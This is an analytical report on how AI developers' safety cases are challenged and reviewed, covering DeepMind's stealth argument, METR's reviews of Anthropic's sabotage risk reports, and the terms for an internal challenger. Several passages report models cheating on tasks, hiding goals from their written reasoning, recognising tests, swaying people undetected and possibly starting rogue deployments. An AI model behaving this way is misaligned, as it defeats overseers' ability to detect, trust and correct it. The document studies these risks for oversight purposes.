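DeepMind's argument that an AI would need exceptional stealth rests on a comparison with employees. The premise, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is that humans under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm. If the AI faces checks at least as strict as those employees face, it could cause severe harm only by evading them better than almost any human can.

In reply, the reviewers cited two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both accidents happened because people had access to a powerful system and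 the ordinary controls failed, and neither required anyone to hide anything.

Taken literally, the premise covers accidents as well as sabotage, so CrowdStrike refutes it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so that case does not refute the premise. It shows how quickly one bad change can do damage, but the reviewers should not have presented it as an equally good counter-example.

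DeepMind probably meant something narrower. In the paragraph supporting the premise, it argues that oversight has historically kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. Accidents don't contradict this, because a company that often misses mistakes can still be good at catching saboteurs. A saboteur may need accomplices or leave traces of a plan, while an honest mistake gives security staff nothing to notice.

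But the accidents weaken the argument about sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a single accepted change could do over a billion dollars of damage. An insider who wanted that outcome could have submitted the same change and called it a mistake. They would have needed knowledge of the system more than stealth. Perhaps companies rarely suffer sabotage on this scale because few employees want to commit it and those who do fear prison. If so, their record is weak evidence about a misaligned AI, which might want to cause harm and not fear punishment.

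Deliberate acts make better counter-examples. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He intended the deception but not the loss. He also had to conceal his positions for months, which partly supports DeepMind's view that an insider needs stealth.

The 2015 Germanwings crash is closer to the premise. The co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden an illness from his employer, but that hardly required the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind could answer that a pilot has far more direct power over lives than any of its staff or models. That may be true, but DeepMind would have to describe its controls to show it.

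The reviewers also had an objection that doesn't depend on analogies. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but they found neither in the paper, only the short paragraph about employees. This undercuts the premise without proving it false, and DeepMind could respond by publishing the threat modelling. A challenger should lead with an objection like this, because DeepMind can't answer it by disputing whether CrowdStrike was a fair comparison.

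### Weighing the evidence

Passing a test is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe measuring the strength of evidence for a claim as (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *b* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

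Suppose a model without stealth would do badly on DeepMind's stealth tests 95% of the time, and a stealthy model only 20% of the time. We can score a bad result as evidence that the model lacks stealth by dividing the difference between these rates by their sum, which gives 0.75 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.65. If stealthy models often did badly on purpose, raising their rate from 20% to 80%, the score would fall to about 0.09.

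The DeepMind reviewers rated the support for claims in words because they thought probabilities would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They also found that nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so DeepMind had, in effect, about three different tests.

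The two reviewers who did this work said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. Counting the distinct tests seems worth doing in any review because it takes little time and anyone can check the count.

A safety case's conclusion can be doubtful even when there is good evidence for every claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of another safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. They concluded that the required confidence would be very hard to reach where the components depend on judgements about the future.

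### Writing counter-cases

A counter-case assembles defeaters into an argument, so readers don't have to work out their combined effect from a list. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, since that team may think of unexpected objections, but they warn that a completely separate team could also raise irrelevant ones.

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases. They argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish inability, that DeepMind had not shown that human oversight was good enough, and that testing a model is insufficient without evidence about how the company manages changes and safety. They were trying to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm would happen.

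The case against the oversight argument uses DeepMind's own results. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. DeepMind can hardly dispute these numbers, but it could question how closely the test resembles its workplace.

The counter-case on testing is more sweeping. The reviewers argue in part that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this from a system's behaviour alone. If that standard applies, no improvement to DeepMind's tests would be enough. The reviewers may be right, and they said the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field. But whoever decides on deployment should know which objections better tests could answer and which rule out the whole approach.

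A counter-case is also easier to write than a safety case, because it needs only one strong defeater. A counter-case therefore isn't a reason to reject a system until somebody has checked that the defeater holds.

### Estimating what is still unfound

A reviewer who finds twenty defeaters may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many defeaters both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

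Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the flaws the first reviewer found. If she finds flaws independently of him, she has probably found about half of all the flaws, and since she found 10, the estimated total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about 4 remain to be found.

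Now suppose that the second reviewer had read her colleague's notes, which steered her towards the flaws he had found. Without the notes, she would still have found 10 flaws, but only 4 in common with him. The estimated total would then have been 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30, with 18 found and 12 remaining. With the notes, the two reviewers found only 16 flaws between them, and the formula gives 4 remaining, which makes the safety case look almost fully checked. If there are really 30 flaws, 14 remain.

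Shared training can have the same effect even if the reviewers never meet. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, so an overlap estimate from those two reviews would be unreliable.

The formula can mislead badly when one side has seen the other's list, as in the DeepMind review. DeepMind had identified ten of the defeaters, and the reviewers listed 20, including those ten. The formula gives 10 × 20 ÷ 10 = 20, which implies that none were left to find, but this overlap can't be used to estimate what both sides missed. The six lists of doubts that the reviewers wrote separately at the start would have been much better suited to the formula.

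*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection, where several people read a document or program to find defects, to 1992. It relies on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers examine the same version.
- They work independently.
- All flaws are equally easy to find.
- Somebody can tell when two reviewers have described the same flaw, and can remove false alarms.

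Flaws in a safety case are rarely equally easy to find. Take a case with 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of spotting. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, so the two reviewers seem to have found nearly all the flaws when they have missed about 16. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw, because they will find few of the same ones.

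In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of capture-recapture on inspections by software professionals at NASA, who had read documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

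An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 sets of conditions. Chapman's correction for small numbers was the best choice for two inspectors. It adds one to each count and to the overlap, applies the formula, and then subtracts one. It led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. In the example above, it gives about 19 flaws with an overlap of 6, and about 28 with an overlap of 4.

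One standard in the simulation was that an inspection should find at least 70% of the defects. By the simple formula, the reviewers who shared notes appear to have found 16 of 20 flaws, or 80%, so they would stop. If they had worked separately, they would have found 18 of 30, or 60%, and would have known to continue.

Nobody seems to have tested the overlap method on safety cases, where it is often debatable whether two objections are the same or whether an objection is a flaw at all. Reviewers should probably treat the estimate as a minimum and give a range, as Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) recommend in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*. Each reviewer should hand in a dated list of objections before talking to the others or reading the developer's own list of doubts. Because the formula counts a vague definition and a false central premise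 as one flaw each, reviewers should also estimate the number of serious flaws separately if there are enough of them to count. Planting known flaws is another way to measure what reviewers miss.

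## Inside and outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases

The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents, so they couldn't say which routes to harm the company had already blocked. Anthropic gave the reviewers of its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 much more information. An inside team and an outside organisation reviewed that report at about the same time. Their reviews can be compared only roughly, because nobody designed them as an experiment and the outsiders read the insiders' draft.

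### One report and two reviewers

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines nine kinds of sabotage, meaning actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. The report credits the inside review to Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR wrote the outside review.

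| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to Anthropic | Employees | Nonprofit with no financial relationship |
| Access | The full text and the same information as the authors | The full text, the inside team's draft review, some internal test evidence, written answers and calls with staff |
| Objections | Some of the framing, and parts of the argument and evidence | Three significant and nine minor issues in the final version |
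| Verdict | The risk is very low | The risk is very low |
| Changes that followed | A revised list of threats and changes to training, which Anthropic credits to the drafting and both reviews together | Corrected passages about training, and more detail on how the model compared with earlier ones |

Anthropic gives shared credit for the largest changes, so nobody can say how much either team contributed to them. The authors also changed their minds without a challenger. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman, the report's lead author, says they had planned to argue separately that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't want to, and that the company would catch it. They gave up the plan when they tried it on a real model and it didn't quite work.

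METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised three significant issues and no critical ones. It defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue as one that would probably change it. The three issues were that the model might pursue a bad goal without mentioning it in its written reasoning, that it might recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

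An earlier version of METR's review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, so the total fell from 23 to 12. Some of the 12 were new, which means that more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation or in other messages, which the count doesn't include. An issue can disappear because the authors fixed the report, because they gave the reviewer a good answer, or because the reviewer gave in, and the totals would look the same in each case. METR says that the published report addressed many of the issues, which favours the first explanation.

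### A wrong answer about training

METR's most useful contribution began when it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions. This assumption mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without changing how it acts.

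Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that its staff had misunderstood one another and that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and conceded in the published version that training probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company says it moved away from this practice in two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

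The challenge got through all three steps, as METR found a flaw and reported it, and Anthropic acted on it. To find the flaw, METR needed a precise question and someone at Anthropic willing to check the answer, but no special skill with AI models. An inside reviewer could have asked the same question and might have had a reply sooner. But the people who gave the wrong answer were also insiders, so inside reviewers still need to check the answers they get.

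The episode shows that an outside reviewer can correct a company's account of its own work if the company answers follow-up questions. It does not establish that an outsider was essential, because METR had the inside team's draft, which could have pointed it towards the question, and both reviewers pressed for improvements to the report.

### How far METR could check the answers

METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what individual employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal chat system for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

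One interview is weak evidence. Suppose one in ten of the employees with relevant knowledge knew something that contradicted the checklist. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee from this group would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and interviewing ten would have a 65% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, and an employee who is worried about a false answer might be more or less likely to volunteer than others.

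METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for other answers. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 resembled earlier models that had caused no disaster, and it gave METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4. METR could not verify the estimate directly, but it persuaded Anthropic to say in the public report that it had shared such a figure, so that readers would know what kind of evidence the redacted passage contained.

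Anthropic read METR's review before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. It made no changes and agreed to link to the review. METR understood that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve the review's conclusions. That understanding was informal, however, and informal understandings are easiest to keep when the reviewer agrees with the company.

A few METR staff had also commented informally on drafts before the official review began on 20 August 2025. British nuclear inspectors would call this advice and would not want the same people to act as challengers later. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a small field, because the few people who can give useful comments on an early draft are often also the best able to review the final one.

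### Why agreement proves so little

Both reviewers accepted the conclusion. Their agreement does not show that both lacked independence, as a sceptic could argue, or that two separate reviews confirmed the conclusion, as a supporter could say, because independent and obliging reviewers would both accept a true conclusion.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95% chance that a report's conclusion is right. An independent reviewer accepts right conclusions 95% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. An obliging reviewer, who wants to please the developer, accepts every right conclusion and 90% of the wrong ones. The independent reviewer therefore accepts about 91% of such reports and the obliging one 99.5%. If the observer initially thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be either kind, an acceptance raises the probability that the reviewer is obliging from 50% to only about 52%. A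 rejection would raise the probability that the reviewer is independent from 50% to about 95%.

Acceptance would be stronger evidence that a reviewer is obliging if the report's conclusion were in real doubt. If the report had a 50% chance of being right, and everything else were the same, acceptance would raise the probability that the reviewer is obliging to 62%. The pilot was therefore a poor test of independence, because few people expected Opus 4 to cause a catastrophe.

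Both teams also depended on Anthropic for most of the evidence, so their two acceptances aren't separate confirmations. The reviewers' comments on individual claims are more informative than the acceptances, because reviewers could disagree with a claim without rejecting the whole report.

### METR's reviews in 2026

METR became more critical in its next reviews, though it still accepted Anthropic's conclusions. The first covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR began on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR published a review of each version of the report, which lets readers see what the challenge changed. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

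One of the four main claims supporting Anthropic's risk assessment was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks its agreement with this claim as "uncertain". METR suspected that the model could tell when it was being tested, and it listed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, for instance, the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR still thought the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

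Two of these objections, METR's main disagreements in 2026, concerned subjects it had already raised in 2025. It had warned then that the model might recognise tests, and had recommended new ways to put an upper limit on what more capable models could do. The repeated objections may mean that Anthropic didn't take the advice seriously enough, but the problems also get harder as models improve. METR thought that tests that could set such a limit were still feasible.

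Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR dropped or downgraded some issues because of the replies. Readers can't examine those replies, but METR labelled the issues they affected. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

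At this stage, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. It didn't, and METR's only change was to reword the description of a minor issue that revealed too much about training. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In future reviews, METR hopes to limit the developer's control to removing sensitive information.

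#### A survey of 16 employees

In the next review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". With only Anthropic's report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would not have shown whether they thought the chance was almost zero or 40%.

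Five of the 16 did not give that answer at first; three thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the people whose answers implied higher risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

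Following up on odd answers is reasonable, but following up only on the less reassuring ones biases the result. If one of the other 11 had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer, nobody would have found out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also points out that staff may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong.

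Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly given the reassuring answer. METR's March review had accepted Anthropic's account that all five changed their minds, and the second look corrected both. METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to correct the public report.

The survey matters to anyone appointing a challenger because the five employees were, in effect, inside dissenters from the conclusion the company was about to publish, and the process turned their disagreement into unanimity. They may all have misunderstood the question, but the report would have been better if it had printed both sets of answers.

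#### Evidence that arrives after the decision

In both 2026 reviews, METR relied on what had happened since the model's release. It would have been less confident in the sabotage report's conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. By the second review, months had passed without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

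This is real evidence, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic had planned to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch, so METR's verdict came too late to affect that decision. The verdict could still affect the next model, or lead Anthropic to restrict the current one. A reviewer who must decide before a launch should ask whether the case would convince her without hindsight, and METR seems to have concluded that the research section would not.

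### Four developers and a quiet way out

METR also tried a broader assessment that did not start from a developer's own argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and supervised AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to being shut down. METR expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

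The terms differed from those of the Anthropic reviews.

| Review | What METR saw | What developers could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Full report, inside review, answers and calls | Check the text for confidential information |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report, inside review, written answers | Remove sensitive information or veto the review |
| Automated research, April 2026 | Supporting evidence, inside review, written answers | Remove sensitive information or veto the review |
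| Four developers, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from each company | Withhold their own information or leave the project, but not veto the report |

In return for more access and more control over its text, METR let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information. A withdrawal is therefore harder to notice than a veto of the Opus 4.6 review would have been, because METR could tell people about that review during it. Readers of the four-company report can't know whether a fifth company joined and left.

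METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with developers affected its work. It required a fairly strong reason to challenge a company's redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Dropping weak claims is good editing, but doing so partly to avoid annoying a developer is also softening, and METR deserves credit for disclosing that it had both motives.

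This supports the suspicion that a reviewer who takes no money can still depend on the organisation it reviews. A reader commented beneath METR's announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may overstate it, since a developer that wants public trust benefits from METR's name. But METR could not examine an unreleased model unless the developer gave it access, while Anthropic could publish its reports without METR.

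#### OpenAI and embedded evaluators

According to METR's 2025 review, METR had earlier evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5 and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, much like the one METR later sent to Anthropic. An evaluator gathers evidence directly and doesn't have to start from the developer's argument. But tests can't reveal everything that happened in training, so METR still needed OpenAI's word on some points. A review of a developer's argument, like the Anthropic reviews, can expose a bad inference but may miss a danger that the developer left out.

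An outsider who works inside the company might be able to do both. The Frontier Risk Report draws on one such exercise at Anthropic, in which an embedded red team looked for weaknesses. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise separately from the four-company project, and METR hopes to arrange similar ones elsewhere.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators. The pledges are only weeks old, so they can't yet be judged by results. Embedding should help evaluators find flaws, since they can question staff in person instead of waiting for written replies. It helps less with reporting those flaws unless evaluators can publish without the company's approval. They would also spend months among the people they assess, and could come to share the company's outlook as employees do.

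### From very low to low

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty.

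METR had come fairly close to giving this reason in March, when it listed examples of cheating and deception and warned that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse. A run of surprising incidents would roughly confirm that warning. But none of METR's examples came from cybersecurity tests, and METR still accepted "very low". It deserves credit for identifying a weak point in the argument, but not for predicting the incidents.

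It is less clear whether the inside team had raised the same concern. Bowman and colleagues describe the team's objections to the 2025 report in terms too general to show that it foresaw incidents of this kind. The August decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Someone at Anthropic therefore argued successfully for the higher rating, but that person could just as easily have been an executive as a reviewer.

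#### A gap outside the outside review

The August report also disclosed a failure that METR had not been asked to look for. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic later searched the contractors' roughly 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it thought the discovery made it more likely that there were other failures it did not know about.

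February's risk report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low". METR had reviewed the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement gave readers no assurance about those two. If an inside reviewer noticed the gap before February, the published report did not reflect it.

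Whoever sets the scope of a review can unintentionally prevent the reviewer from finding certain flaws. Readers told that "METR reviewed the risk report" therefore need to know which part METR reviewed.

#### A review by the company's own model

Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, review a draft of the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published its review, which begins by disclosing the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report on Claude models.

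The review calls the section it covered largely faithful, but makes three criticisms. One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. Anthropic had also removed all details of an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment, although the company could have published a version without the sensitive parts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

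The public knows that senior staff disagreed about the rating because this review mentioned the disagreement. The model had more access than most outsiders get, and it had no salary or friendships at stake. But Anthropic had trained it, written its instructions and controlled whether anyone saw the result. If the model shares a blind spot with the models it is assessing, its speed and access won't help. Its criticisms are most useful when someone else with access to the records can check them.

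### The developers' case for inside review

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader describes the team as a "second line of defense". The people who run the tests and build the safeguards are the first line, and his team looks for holes in their work. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy consider feedback from inside teams when making their final decisions. An inside team can give feedback on every report, whereas an outside reviewer may see only the sections the company sends.

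Outside review also takes a lot of arranging. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for, which files to share and how staff should respond. The report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Along the way, the company learned that an untracked problem with file permissions, which an outsider would have had little reason to ask about, mattered to two or three of the nine routes to harm.

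Inside reviewers can also be hard to convince. The stress-testing team deliberately builds models that misbehave. In one project, it trained models to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The team's leader wants such examples partly as test cases for safety arguments, and partly as evidence that could justify a pause in development if nobody can make a good one. Researchers who do this work have a professional reason to take danger seriously, which should give them some independence of belief.

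But specialising can also create blind spots. Anthropic's 2025 report used experiments on models trained to misbehave as evidence that its auditors could detect hidden problems. METR replied that the experiments might overstate this ability, because the bad behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. An inside specialist could make the same criticism, and may well have done so, but it is probably easier to criticise someone else's field.

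### The critics' case against it

The main objection to inside review is that the company controls what happens to a finding. The stress-testing team reports to people who also want to release models, and the company decides what to redact. An inside reviewer can win or lose an argument without the public ever learning of it. Publishing the inside review, as Anthropic did in 2025, partly answers this objection, although reviewers may soften their wording if they know the company will publish it.

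Critics can also point out that the pilot put little pressure on anyone, since the reviewers agreed with the authors and no launch depended on the result. An in-house team that performs well under those conditions may behave differently when its objection would delay an important product. The same is true of an outside reviewer whose access depends on the company, so this is a reason to watch both kinds of reviewer more closely as models become more dangerous, not to prefer one over the other.

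An outside audit that the company can't decline would be a stronger check. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand one for these risk reports but had not done so when the August report appeared. The trust may have thought the existing reviews were good enough, but an unused power gives readers little reason for confidence in a particular report.

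Not every outside reader became more suspicious after reading the August report. TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits to having been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it could have kept to itself. This counts in favour of the company's candour. But the praise holds only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", and readers can't check that from the report because Anthropic chose what to leave out.

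## Setting and testing the terms of an employed challenger

An employed challenger has a stake in her company's success, but the company decides who hires her, who reads her findings and who has to answer them. Many companies already make these decisions for internal audit, a team of employees that checks whether the company's risk management works. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that the companies building the most advanced AI models should have such a team too.

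He relies on the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line helps and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of core operations, is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Anthropic's stress-testing team would count as a second line, so the company would still need a third.

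Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it. He also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Better terms of appointment mainly protect against capture, and most add friction.

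### Appointment, pay and reporting line

The safest choice is for a committee of the board to appoint the challenger for a fixed term and hold the sole power to dismiss her. A project director who dislikes her findings then can't remove her. But directors may know too little about the work to judge whether a candidate is good or just confident, and a fixed term keeps a poor challenger in the job. Executives could propose candidates, provided the committee has a real choice. The arrangement also relies on the board being independent of the chief executive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, mention Schuett's concern that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

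The same committee can set her pay in advance, with no company shares and no bonus that depends on a launch. Shares can be a large part of what a technology company offers, so leaving them out may put off good candidates, and the company would probably have to pay more in cash. A bonus for every flaw she finds would be a mistake, because it would reward a long list of trivial objections. The committee should also guarantee her an equivalent post elsewhere in the company when her term ends, because a protected salary won't help much if her next job depends on a manager whose project she criticised.

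The challenger should report to the committee and meet it without the chief executive present. But engineers may then start to treat her as an inspector and stop telling her things, which makes flaws harder to find.

Anthropic has a different arrangement. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff feedback on a draft risk report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, then send their decision and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors therefore usually see the feedback after the decision, although the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the company's case depends heavily on how little its models add to the risk that other developers already create. Sending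 the directors the feedback when the executives receive it would take almost no extra effort.

### Access and starting date

A challenger needs all the material the authors had, and the right to ask for more. Gomez and colleagues sort this material into four kinds: structural, such as organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as code and logs. Technical access gives the best assurance, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely. They suggest limiting access by level or by time, or having reviewers work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for sensitive material. An employed challenger has an advantage here because the company already trusts her with some of its secrets.

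Access is of limited use to a challenger if somebody else decides what she examines. In internal audit, the head of the team proposes a plan and the board approves it, so a project's managers don't set the limits of its review. A challenger with the same right to propose what she reviews could have asked about the contractor platforms that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out, if she had thought of them.

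The review should start when there is a complete draft and before anyone has promised a launch date. A review at this stage takes time that competitors may use. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a 30-day review would take up about 27% of the time between launches. An annual review would take less time overall, but about three models would come out between reviews.

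A challenger could save time by checking approval rules and access controls in a quiet month between launches, then spending the weeks before a launch on the new model. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, and findings about who may approve or stop a release to last much longer.

Anthropic's timetable still allows outside reviewers to give their verdict after the board and the Trust have considered the risk report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and the company asks them to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

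### Replies, publication and delay

The person who will sign the approval should answer each serious objection in writing before signing. If the authors reply instead, the signatory may never read the objection. Replies take senior people's time, and a cautious challenger may file 60 objections so that nobody can accuse her of missing one. She could rank them and require an answer only to the top ten. British nuclear operators already have to reply formally to a letter of safety concern. Anthropic's procedure requires the company to collect and circulate internal feedback, but not to answer each point.

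Publishing the challenger's dissent in her own words protects it best, because the company then can't summarise it into something milder. But she may soften it herself if she knows journalists will read it, or lawyers may take weeks to clear it. The company could keep a full version for the board, publish a shorter one, and have an outsider confirm that the two agree. Anthropic does part of this by sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom would probably notice a misleading public version. Anthropic's policy also lets outside reviewers publish criticism of how the company treated them, provided they don't reveal confidential information.

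Finally, somebody has to be able to delay the approval. I am wary of a permanent veto, because colleagues may check less carefully if they expect the challenger to stop anything dangerous.

A safer option is to let the challenger pause an approval for ten working days, during which the board committee must hear her objection and decide. Suppose a pause costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the flaw she suspects is real. The pause is then worth its cost if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 2%. A limit of three pauses a year would discourage frivolous ones, but it could also prevent her from pausing an approval over a serious flaw once she had used all three.

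### Which rules bind, and whom

Most of the rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest concern outsiders.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic, voluntarily | Outside reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there |
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | AI developers that sign the code | The company chooses who provides assurance and how to organise it |
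| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result |
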